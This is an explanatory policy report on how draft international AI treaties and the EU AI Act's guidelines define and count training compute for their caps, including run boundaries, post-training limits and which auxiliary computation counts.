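# Counting Rules for Training Compute in Draft International AI Treaties

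## What a training compute cap counts, and which texts contain one

Developers train an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by running a very long calculation on specialised computer chips. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in that calculation. A training compute cap legally bars developers from using more than a set number of operations to train a model, or requires them to get permission first. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several draft international agreements that contain such a cap, but no state has yet bound itself to one.

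The figure in a cap means little without a rule for what computation to count. Developers now train in stages, often starting from a model that another company has trained, and they may train it on text generated by a third model. A developer who counts only the main stage will declare a smaller total than one who counts everything. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, records a disagreement among researchers over what to include. Some would count only the first stage of training, while others would add later training and even the computation used to run the finished model.

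### The vocabulary of training

A model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training changes. The largest models have trillions of them. Models process and produce text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word.

Training repeats a cycle of forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the computer uses the parameters to predict the next token from a stretch of tokens. In the backward pass, it traces the error in that prediction back through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Running a finished model to answer a question, called inference, needs only forward passes.

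A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is the count of these steps, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. Writers use 1e24 to mean a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 running continuously at that speed would need about 32 years to perform 1e24 operations.

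Pre-training is the first, large-scale stage of training, on general data such as web pages and books. Post-training is any training after that, and the model it starts from is called the base model. Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers or sequences of actions (rollouts), a scoring procedure grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger.

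Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation make training compute harder to count, because part of their compute goes into forward passes that don't change any parameters. These passes generate the rollouts, synthetic text or teacher model's answers that a model is then trained on. They can take a large number of operations, and on the chips they may look much like ordinary use of a model.

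### Why drafters cap compute

The drafters worry about what a model can do, so a limit on capability would be a more direct rule than a compute cap. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer a capability limit but rejected it because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that once a dangerous model has been trained, it may be too late to contain it.

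Developers choose a model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, and can calculate the compute from these in advance, so nobody should cross a compute limit by accident, as they might cross a capability limit.

Outsiders can also check training compute, at least for large runs, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft nonetheless requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that MIRI admits inspectors probably cannot enforce reliably. The slowness of small clusters partly makes up for this. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 1e24 FLOP,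 and somebody might well notice a run that long.

Compute is also roughly linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and how well the resulting model predicts text. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Compute tracks cost as well, and MIRI puts a run of 1e24 FLOP at around a million dollars. MIRI adapted these arguments from a 2025 study of compute thresholds by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the EU's Joint Research Centre (the JRC study).

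The main weakness is that training compute tracks capability only loosely, because better data and algorithms yield a more capable model from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and MIRI suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, a 1e24 FLOP run two years after drafting would produce a model as capable as a 9e24 FLOP run did at drafting, which is more than the roughly 4e24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025. A cap set safely below the frontier at drafting could lose that margin before any state ratified the treaty.

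The drafters have two partial remedies. The first is to lower the threshold over time, at a yearly conference or more often. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revisions as frequent as every couple of months. The second is to restrict research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than a cap and which MIRI says it is not excited about. Even with both in place, MIRI calls its threshold of 1e24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

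The scaling laws are also narrow evidence. They describe error in text prediction, which matters only once it is tied to real abilities, and they hold only for fixed algorithms and data. They come from pre-training. Researchers know much less about how far compute in post-training or at inference raises performance, so 1e23 FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than 1e23 FLOP of pre-training. A cap that adds the two together counts them equally for lack of a better conversion rate.

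The alternatives to compute have worse problems. Scholefield and colleagues found that the number of parameters correlates with compute but is harder to monitor, that data quality has no standard measure, and that a model's design is hard to reduce to a number. Tests of dangerous capabilities remain immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that they cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat compute as a first filter for picking out the models worth testing. That seems reasonable, but a ban at a fixed amount of compute requires a stronger claim.

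Careful counting of training compute lets two governments that distrust each other reach the same figure for the same model. It does little to make the cap safer, because compute is such a rough proxy. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a count that is wrong by a factor of two amounts to seven or eight months of algorithmic progress, which is well within the drafters' own uncertainty about where to set the cap. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps on similar grounds. They argue that a number avoids disputes over the meaning of words, and point to the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A number does this only if both sides count the same way, and MIRI lists unresolved ambiguities in FLOP accounting among the drawbacks of its own approach.

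### The draft texts

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a complete draft treaty of fourteen articles that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Under the draft, states would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 1e24 FLOP. They would regulate systems between that threshold and a "Danger Threshold" of 1e21 FLOP, and developers of these systems would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules.

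The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft) prohibits any training run above 1e24 FLOP and any post-training run above 1e23 FLOP. The lower cap is meant for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 1e24 FLOP to train by mid-2025, and the parameters of many are public. Governments cannot stop people from using the public models, but they can try to stop large modifications. For runs of 1e22 FLOP or more, a state must report the run before it starts and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, so the first count is in practice a forecast.

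Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher numbers. Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lays out a plan for not building human-level general AI. An appendix to the essay, which first went online in 2023, gives an example with a limit of 1e27 FLOP on training and a limit of 1e20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. The example, which is not a treaty, opens with the US government asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed the training limit. The request also covers foreign companies that do business in the United States or use American-made chips. Companies operating in the United States would register runs above 1e25 FLOP.

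Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a treaty that does not specify a number for its compute threshold. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Above the threshold, developers would face audits, and states would have to pause development of any model whose risks the institutes judged unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, to which two of the three authors belong, calls this a conditional AI safety treaty.

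Scholefield and colleagues report thresholds from three more proposals. Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve models above 1e23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5e25. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring firms to have a licence from 1e24. The campaign group PauseAI sets its threshold at 1e25 and combines it with parameter count and expected capabilities, though it concedes that the capability criterion may be hard to enforce.

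| Text | Author and date | Legal status | Cap | What the cap applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | Miotti, November 2023 | Unofficial treaty template | Ban above 1e24 FLOP; regulation from 1e21 | An AI system |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Bilge, 2023, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues | Unofficial proposal | Ban above 2.5e25 FLOP; joint laboratory only from 1e23 | A model |
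| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre, February 2025 edition | Essay with a worked example | 1e27 FLOP for training; 1e20 FLOP/s for running; registration from 1e25 | A complete model |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Recommendation in a research paper | No figure; audits above a line that safety institutes would set | A model |
| MIRI draft | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Illustrative example | Ban above 1e24 FLOP, or 1e23 for post-training; advance report from 1e22 | A single training run |
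| EU AI Act (for comparison) | European Union, 2024 | Binding law in the EU | No ban; extra duties above 1e25 FLOP | A general-purpose AI model |

The last column can matter as much as the figures. The MIRI draft appears to let a developer keep each run below the cap while the model's cumulative total exceeds it. The 2023 compute-cap draft refers to the compute required to develop a system, which suggests a total, but it gives no method for calculating one. In a forum post introducing that draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti's collaborator invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail.

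The two drafts also treat existing models differently, although both set the cap at 1e24 FLOP. The 2023 compute-cap draft would have states prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the cap. It makes no exception for older systems, so the dozens of existing models above 1e24 FLOP would become illegal to run. The MIRI draft allows their continued use and permits post-training on them up to 1e23 FLOP.

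The two versions of the MIRI draft use the same FLOP figures but have different approval rules. In the published paper, American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site must approve a run above 1e22 FLOP in writing before it begins. In the online version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, such a run counts as approved if the international authority does not respond within thirty days, but the authority can take longer if it gives notice. Both versions allow exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and an excepted run may exceed 1e24 FLOP.

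The thresholds have not changed in 2026. MIRI's *Summary*, from May, restates all three and includes an estimate that about 30 models had passed 1e25 FLOP as of 2025, GPT-4 being the first. In July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement in conference proceedings under the same title. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys existing treaties for conditions under which states might relax such limits.

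### Legal force, and why the EU's rules are useful

As of early October 2026, none of these caps is in force between states. The MIRI draft claims no official standing. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says it was written by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and the paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

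Two texts on AI from September 2026 contain no compute limit. Twenty countries and the European Union endorsed a statement from the Finnish president's office calling for testing before release, access for independent evaluators and common safety standards. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' opinion column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, which concluded that no international framework of any consequence governs the development of frontier models. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". No other government is party to it, and a former US government negotiator wrote in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nothing in it legally compels the signers to change their behaviour.

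The most useful counting rules therefore come from a law with a different purpose, the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 1e25 FLOP. Developers may still train models above that threshold, but they must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models (the Commission guidelines) sets out what training compute includes. Companies have to apply that rule to real models, so the Commission had to answer questions that the treaty drafters could postpone. The MIRI draft, for instance, leaves much of its detail to unwritten annexes.

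A treaty could borrow the Commission's method, but it may not suit a ban as well as it suits the AI Act. An authority that imposes duties can count generously because an overcount only adds some testing and paperwork, whereas under a ban the same overcount would stop a run that should have been legal.

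## Deciding where one training run ends and the next begins

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues caps the size of a training run, so anyone applying it must decide which computation belongs to the same run before adding anything up. Under Article II, the parties presume that unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. Article XII lets a state respond to credible evidence of such development with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. Whether an attack was lawful could therefore depend on whether the developer had carried out one run or two.

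### The definitions, phrase by phrase

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The phrase "any computational process" sets no limit on place, duration or ownership, so it could cover an afternoon's work on one machine or a year's work shared among several companies. Optimising parameters means adjusting them to improve performance, so prompting a finished model does not count. Gradient-based methods are the usual cycle of forward and backward passes, and "other search" would include, for example, a program that makes random changes to the parameters and keeps the helpful ones.

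The examples that follow include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", self-play (in which a model learns by competing with copies of itself) and curriculum training (in which the material gets harder as training proceeds). All this helps an inspector decide whether an activity is training, but not where a run starts or stops, or when two computations make up one run.

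The same article defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets so that it learns general patterns, "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". Reinforcement learning counts as pre-training if it comes before that adaptation. Post-training covers any later run and "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force".

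The online version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II*, has the same three definitions word for word, except that "Treaty" replaces "Agreement". The paper names and defines its three FLOP thresholds, while the online version only states the figures in its article on training. The paper also restricts runs above 1e22 FLOP to a whitelist of approved techniques, and the online articles on definitions and training have no such restriction. Neither version has a clause that adds separate runs together.

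Scher and colleagues wrote the thresholds in terms of training runs, but their commentary suggests that they seem to have meant the total compute used to train a model. A note on Article II describes the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI", and the body of the paper refers to "total training FLOP", a phrase kept in the 2026 conference version. Their comparisons with existing models also use totals. For example, their figure for DeepSeek-R1 includes about 3e24 FLOP that DeepSeek had already used for V3, the earlier model from which it made R1.

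The 2023 compute-cap draft does not define a training run. The term appears only in an example of an emergency plan, where a state must be able to stop a training run as it crosses the threshold. Miotti's wording, a cap on the compute "required to develop" a system, handles successive runs better because they all go into the same system. But "required" might mean the compute the developer actually used or the least that would have been enough. Miotti also leaves "system" undefined, and a commercial AI system may contain several models.

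### Run, model or developer

A treaty can cap training compute per run, per model or per developer over some period. The choice affects whether the same amount of training complies. Each row below covers 4.5e23 FLOP of post-training, with a cap of 1e23 FLOP applied to each unit in turn.

| Activity | Cap per run | Cap per model | Cap per developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer carries out a single run of 4.5e23 | Over | Over | Over |
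| One developer carries out five runs of 9e22 on one model in a year | Within | Over | Over |
| One developer carries out one run of 9e22 on each of five models in a year | Within | Within | Over |
| Five developers in turn train the same model further, with 9e22 each | Within | Over | Within |
| One developer trains one model further, with 9e22 a year for five years | Within | Over | Within |

A training run is the easiest unit to observe, because it is a job on particular chips and an inspector can watch it start and finish. A cap per model more directly addresses what the drafters fear, since any dangerous ability would be in the finished model, however many jobs produced it. But it needs a rule for when a modified model is still the same model. The workable rule is that a model trained from another model's parameters inherits that model's compute count.

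A cap per developer would limit all of a company's training, including experiments that never lead to a product. It would also penalise a firm that adapts fifty small models for fifty hospitals, and it would reward a firm that sets up subsidiaries. As the fourth row shows, it misses a model trained by several developers in turn. Neither treaty draft uses it, though the MIRI draft has a rough equivalent for unmonitored hardware. It allows anyone to run at most sixteen H100s outside a declared facility, and these can perform about 5e23 FLOP in a year on the drafters' assumptions about chip efficiency.

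### Five runs of 9e22

Suppose a company takes an openly released model from 2025, which predates the agreement, and trains it further in five successive runs. Each run uses 9e22 FLOP and starts from the previous run's final parameters. The cap on post-training is 1e23 FLOP, so each run is legal on its own, but together they use 4.5e23 FLOP, four and a half times the cap.

The compute from these runs should arguably be added together. The whole series is arguably one "computational process" that optimises one model's parameters, and the commentary refers to total operations. The post-training cap is also meant to prevent large modifications of older models, and 4.5e23 FLOP is a large modification whether or not the company pauses partway through.

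The case against adding the five runs together is stronger. Article IV bans "any post-training run" above the threshold, in the singular, and the draft defines post-training as a run after pre-training, which leaves room for several on the same model. The drafters also knew how to write a rule against splitting, since Article V forbids states to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape the limit on cluster size. A company's lawyers would point out that Article IV has no similar rule for runs. Under the current draft, the five runs are probably legal.

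These runs would be noticed, since each is large enough to need an advance report and, under the paper's version, the inspectors' approval. An inspector who saw the second report could refuse. But that protection depends on an official's discretion, and the company could avoid it by splitting the work into smaller runs. Fifty runs of 9e21 FLOP also total 4.5e23 FLOP, and the draft lets anyone carry out runs of 9e21 FLOP without oversight or approval. On sixteen H100s, each run would take under a week, and all fifty would take about eleven months.

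Drafters could copy the anti-splitting rule from Article V and forbid anyone to divide a training run to evade a threshold. The rule is short and would harm few honest developers, but an accuser would have to prove intent, and the company could nearly always give an innocent reason for starting a new run, such as fresh data or a fault that needed fixing. A firmer clause would read: "All post-training that descends from the same pre-trained model counts as one post-training run." This clause would not require proof of intent, but someone would have to keep a running total of the post-training compute used on all models descended from each pre-trained model.

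Keeping a running total for each model is a serious burden when models are openly released. Thousands of people may download the same model, and each copy would then have its own total. A small company that starts from a copy that others have already trained with 9.5e22 FLOP would have only 5e21 left before reaching the limit, and it might have no way of knowing. The authority couldn't tell it either, since runs below 1e22 don't have to be reported. To make the totals complete, the drafters would have to lower the reporting threshold and cover the hobbyists they meant to exempt.

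The parties could make such a change without amending the agreement. Article III allows the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's enforcement agency, to propose new technical definitions, which the United States or China may veto. The body's head also has emergency powers to change the FLOP thresholds for thirty days, but not the definition of a run. If a developer were splitting runs, the head could respond quickly only by lowering the thresholds for everyone.

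### Restarts

Large training jobs stop often because they use thousands of chips, and some of them fail. Developers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the other information needed to continue, and reload the latest one after a failure. Counting each restart as a new run would be unworkable, since a developer could then escape any cap by switching the machines off and on again.

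A pause is harder to classify when something changes during it. A developer might stop at 5e23 FLOP, wait a month, add new data, change the training settings and resume. The chips then do much the same arithmetic as in the five-run series, where each job also starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so only the paperwork distinguishes the two cases.

The reporting rules in the MIRI draft contain a partial test for whether a training run has ended. When the enforcement agency reviews a run in advance, it also approves a set of small modifications that the developer may make during training. A change within the approved set presumably continues the same run, while a larger one would need a new report. If the new report also restarts the compute count, however, a developer could use more compute in total by making more large changes.

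A clause could provide that training which resumes from saved parameters continues the earlier run, however long the interruption and whatever has changed. This would stop developers from splitting a run to stay under the cap. However, nearly all post-training also resumes from saved parameters, so the clause would count it as part of the pre-training run and turn the cap per run into a cap per model. To keep the run as the unit, drafters could add a limit, for example that only training under the same declared plan counts as a continuation, but developers would then write their plans to suit the rule.

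### Searches and discarded branches

Before a large run, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as how far each step moves the parameters. To choose them, developers usually train many small models with different settings and compare the results.

Here Scher and colleagues do combine separate computations, because their definition treats a large-scale search as a single training run. Suppose a search consists of 300 trainings of 4e20 FLOP each. Each training is far below the reporting threshold, but the search counts as one run of 1.2e23 FLOP, which the state must report. However, the definition refers to "an AI's parameters", while the search produces 300 different models. The drafters also do not specify how many trainings, or how much compute, make a search "large-scale". A developer could describe the same 300 trainings as a few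 dozen unrelated experiments.

The draft also doesn't add the search to the run it serves. If the developer then uses 9e23 FLOP for pre-training, the draft treats the two as separate, legal runs, although together they total 1.02e24 FLOP, just above the cap. The drafters could require that computation used to choose a run's settings count towards that run. But one search often informs several models, so the developer would have to divide its computation among them, and inspectors would need access to research records to check the division. It is doubtful whether the search belongs in the count at all, since none of its parameters end up in the final model, but the answer depends on the test for inclusion.

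Discarded branches are harder, because they have the same parameters as the final model until the two split. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model for 6e23 FLOP and saves a checkpoint. Training continues for another 2e23 FLOP, but the errors rise instead of falling. The engineers return to the checkpoint, change a setting and train for a further 3.5e23 FLOP. The finished model has 9.5e23 FLOP in its own history, below the cap of 1e24, although the chips have performed 1.15e24.

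The wording better supports the higher figure, because Scher and colleagues define FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done", and the chips performed the operations on the abandoned branch. The developer could reply that the abandoned branch was a separate run of 2e23 FLOP, which is legal by itself. The text has no rule for where a run ends, so neither side can use it to settle the matter.

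Excluding discarded branches from the count would be risky, because developers can discard branches on purpose. Someone might train eight branches from one checkpoint, test them all and keep the best, and that selection can itself improve the model. The drafters could write: "Computation on any branch counts towards the run from which it departs, whether or not the developer keeps the result." This rule would burden honest developers whose runs suffer faults. A fault near the end could push a planned 9.5e23 run over the cap, and the agreement would then require the developer to halt it, so developers would have to plan runs well below the cap. The drafters could allow a margin for faults, say five per cent, but developers would soon treat it as part of the cap.

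### Training with no end date

Some models need regular updates, such as to follow the news or learn from their users. Suppose a developer trains an existing model with 5e20 FLOP each day, which six H100s could handle on the drafters' assumptions about chip speed. If the whole process counts as one run, it reaches the reporting threshold of 1e22 FLOP after 20 days and the post-training cap of 1e23 FLOP after 200. If each day counts as a separate run, no run reaches either limit.

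The advance estimate of total FLOP is also a poor fit for training with no planned end, because there is no total to estimate. The simplest fix is to make the developer declare a maximum and count all training compute from the first day against it. Once the developer reached that maximum, the model could no longer learn anything new and the developer would have to replace it.

A rolling limit, such as 1e23 FLOP in any twelve months, would let useful services continue, but it would also let a model's total training compute grow indefinitely. A developer who used 2.7e20 FLOP a day would always comply, and after five years would have put about 5e23 FLOP into the model. Given how fast algorithms have improved, the later compute would probably add more capability than the earlier compute.

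### One model trained in two places

Two teams can train copies of the same model at different sites and combine them. If the sites exchange updates throughout training, the work is clearly one computational process. Sometimes, though, each team trains alone and someone averages the two sets of parameters at the end. Averaging can work well when both copies started from the same parameters and have not diverged too far.

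Suppose two teams each spend 9e22 FLOP training a copy of the same older model, so each run is below the post-training cap. If the model has 8 billion parameters, averaging the two copies takes about 16 billion more operations, which one H100 could perform in a small fraction of a second. It is doubtful that averaging counts as a "search/learning" method at all. The merged model draws on 1.8e23 FLOP of training, but no run exceeded the cap.

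Other articles of the MIRI draft help a little. The definition of a chip cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", so two linked sites may count as one cluster and both be inspected, though their FLOP would still be counted separately. The paper's whitelist could leave out merging techniques for runs above 1e22. A note on whistleblowers gives "prohibited distributed training methods" as an example of a breach of Article IV, although the whitelist is the only such prohibition in that article.

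The two versions also restrict different research. The paper's version restricts research on distributed training that would enable superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and on methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research on distributed or decentralised training in general and doesn't mention evading thresholds. Both versions restrict developing such methods, but parameter averaging is already familiar.

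A clause for this case could read: "When anyone combines the parameters of two or more models, the result carries the sum of their training computation, with any shared history counted once." The last phrase matters because both copies descend from the same model, and a simple sum would count that model's training twice. States would also have to share records. If one team worked in France and the other in Japan, each government would see one legal run, and only the enforcement agency, with both reports, could calculate the total.

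### Where pre-training stops

For a model that a developer starts after the agreement takes effect, the draft allows 1e24 FLOP for pre-training and 1e23 FLOP for any post-training run. A run between those limits is therefore legal only if it counts as pre-training.

A developer might train a new model on general text for 6e23 FLOP, then alternate for another 3e23 FLOP between more general text and reinforcement learning on logic puzzles and programming tasks. If all of this counts as pre-training, the total is 9e23 FLOP and the run is legal. If pre-training ended when the puzzles began, the last 3e23 FLOP counts as post-training and is three times the post-training cap.

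The drafters' cutoff, "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation", does not settle which it is. The developer can argue that the puzzles teach general reasoning, and the definition expressly allows reinforcement learning within pre-training. An inspector can reply that programming is a domain. Taken literally, the word "any" makes the rule even stricter. If the developer put a batch of programming exercises into the data after the first 1e23 FLOP, the remaining 8e23 would all be post-training. Few general datasets would count as pre-training data under that reading, since ordinary web text is full of code and exam questions.

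The draft also requires post-training to be a run that comes after pre-training, so the line between the two depends on the same missing rule about where runs end. A developer who never stops the job could claim there was no second run, and therefore no post-training. The draft would then favour developers who blend the stages over those who keep them separate, although separate stages are easier to inspect.

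A model that is half trained when the agreement takes effect poses a similar problem. Suppose it has received 5e23 FLOP by that day and its developer plans another 4e23. If the half-trained model is already "an AI created before" the agreement, the remaining training counts as post-training and is four times the cap. The developer would do better to delete the model and start again with the full 1e24 available. If the model doesn't count as created, developers would hurry to start as many runs as possible before the date. The drafters could settle this by listing every run unfinished on that date and fixing its remaining allowance, but they would have to negotiate over models that companies regard as trade secrets.

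It is unclear whether the lower cap applies to new models. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that it "is meant to apply" to AIs that predate the agreement. But their definition of the threshold mentions such models only as an example, and the operative article covers any post-training run. MIRI's explanation of its choice of thresholds also restates the ban without limiting it to older models. A new model with 5e23 FLOP of pre-training and a separate reinforcement learning run of 3e23 FLOP complies if the notes govern and breaches the agreement if the article does.

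Drafters could separate pre-training from post-training by technique, treating all reinforcement learning as post-training. Inspectors could apply that rule by reading the code, but it would limit new models to 1e23 FLOP of reinforcement learning in any one run, and developers would look for training methods that have the same effect under another name. Drafters could instead ask the developer to declare in advance the step at which pre-training ends, which is simple to check, though developers could easily abuse it.

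A better solution is to drop the distinction between pre-training and post-training for new models. Each would have a single allowance of 1e24 FLOP for all its training, and the cap of 1e23 FLOP would apply only to the total training that an older model receives after the agreement takes effect. Inspectors would no longer have to decide what counts as adaptation, but they would still have to trace which earlier models each model was built from. The rule would also be stricter than the present draft for any developer who planned to use the full 1e24 FLOP on pre-training and post-train afterwards.

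## Choosing a test for which computation counts

Developers do a lot of computation around a training run. They filter data, generate examples, train smaller models to grade answers, test half-finished versions of the model and run experiments they later abandon. Even after the parties agree where a run starts and stops, they need a test for which of this work counts toward its total. Four tests are available. MIRI lists activities, the JRC study applies two questions to each computation, the European Commission counts whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, and Aguirre traces every computation the model depends on.

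### A list of named activities

To apply the MIRI draft, an inspector compares each job on the developer's chips with the activities named in the definition of a training run. The inspector needs only the developer's job records and training code. The named activities follow the word "including", so an unlisted job still counts if it fits the rest of the definition.

Two parties counting honestly would reach similar totals for ordinary pre-training. Their totals could differ widely for an activity that the drafters named without specifying how much of it counts, such as "iterative self-play". For example, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system used about 5.4e13 FLOP to choose each move and about 1e11 to learn from it. Someone who counts the games gets a total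 about 540 times larger than someone who counts only the learning, and both could cite MIRI's definition.

Data generation invites a similar dispute. The online version at If Anyone Builds It mentions data curation and data generation in its definition of "methods used to create frontier models", but not in its definition of a training run. A developer's lawyer would argue that the drafters left data generation out of the count on purpose.

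Erben and colleagues warn that rules built around particular techniques would also need constant revision and might still lag behind what developers do.

### Updates to the model and the inputs made for them

Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default, so that a training method counts unless the rules exempt it. They argue that no regulator can predict future methods. They admit, for example, that a year earlier they would probably not have expected DeepSeek to spend roughly 20% of R1's compute on post-training. A stable default also helps developers plan. Without one, a company might build a model around a technique that falls outside the definition, and the regulator might then add that technique before release. They also want figures from different companies to be comparable.

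For any doubtful technique, the developer asks whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. If either answer is yes, the computation counts. The computation that generated AlphaGo Zero's games counts under the second question, because the games reflected how the system played at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

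The default presumption covers only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, so it excludes data preparation, failed experiments and the generation of reusable data. A treaty would also need to change the word "final". Erben and colleagues refer to the final deployed model, which suits a law about products on a market, but a ban has to cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

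Applying the test requires knowing where each training input came from and when the developer made it. Most of this is in the developer's records. Agreeing on what "model-specific" means is harder, as one of the study's examples shows. The developers of Tülu 405B, an open model, used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. They collected answers to a set of prompts from the model itself and from other models, and had another model grade them. Erben and colleagues leave out the answers because other developers could reuse them. They count the probabilities that the starting version of the model assigned to each answer, because these are useless for any other model.

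But the model in training also produced some of the answers, so they depend on its state. An inspector could reasonably count the compute used to generate them. This makes little difference here, since the step took about 5e20 FLOP and the model's earlier training took about 4e25. In reinforcement learning, rollouts can take far more compute, so whether a run is legal could depend on whether they count.

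The study's annex gives three conditions for excluding a computation: it does not directly update the final parameters, its output never feeds into the updates, and the developer could have done it at any time without affecting the result. Erben and colleagues don't specify whether a developer must meet one condition or all three. If one is enough, AlphaGo Zero's games are excluded, because playing a game does not directly update the parameters. If all three are necessary, generating reusable synthetic data counts, because the data feeds into the updates. Both results contradict the study's examples, so a treaty should use the two questions but not the three conditions.

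### Everything that contributed to capabilities

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets a general rule that companies should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes compute used to generate training data that is not public, and to train any earlier models whose parameters the company has merged into the new one. The annex does not list everything that counts, because training methods are too varied and change too fast.

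The rule applies to the 1e25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission also uses a 1e23 FLOP threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model can have a different correct total for each threshold.

The Commission gives six examples of compute that companies need not include:

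- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model, such as evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- work that improves the model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research, or failed experiments in data generation
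- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

The European Commission warns that this list may change, and it may have changed already. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) reports that an earlier draft counted the training of teacher models. A law firm's summary of the final text, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), still appears to count the original model's compute towards a distilled one.

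Some of the exclusions have unclear limits. Suppose red-teamers run thousands of automated attacks on a model, and the developer then trains the model on the ones that succeeded. The red-teaming has produced training data, so it is no longer purely diagnostic. The developer should arguably count the compute used for the failed attacks too, since the Commission counts discarded samples when a developer generates private data.

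The exclusion for lessons learnt by humans depends on whether a person was involved. If an engineer reads the results of 300 small trainings and picks the best settings, the company can leave those trainings out of its count. If a program picks the settings and starts the main run by itself, no human has learnt anything, so on a literal reading the 300 trainings count, even though the chips do the same arithmetic in both cases.

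To apply the general rule, a company has to judge cause and effect and find out how its suppliers made any private data they sold to it. Honest parties would agree about parameter updates and mostly about the six exclusions, but a lot of computation falls into neither group. For example, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that developers use models to assess and filter training data. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so filtering 15 trillion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model takes about 3e22 FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. This filtering counts under the Commission's rule because it contributes to capabilities, but Erben and colleagues would typically exclude it as data preparation.

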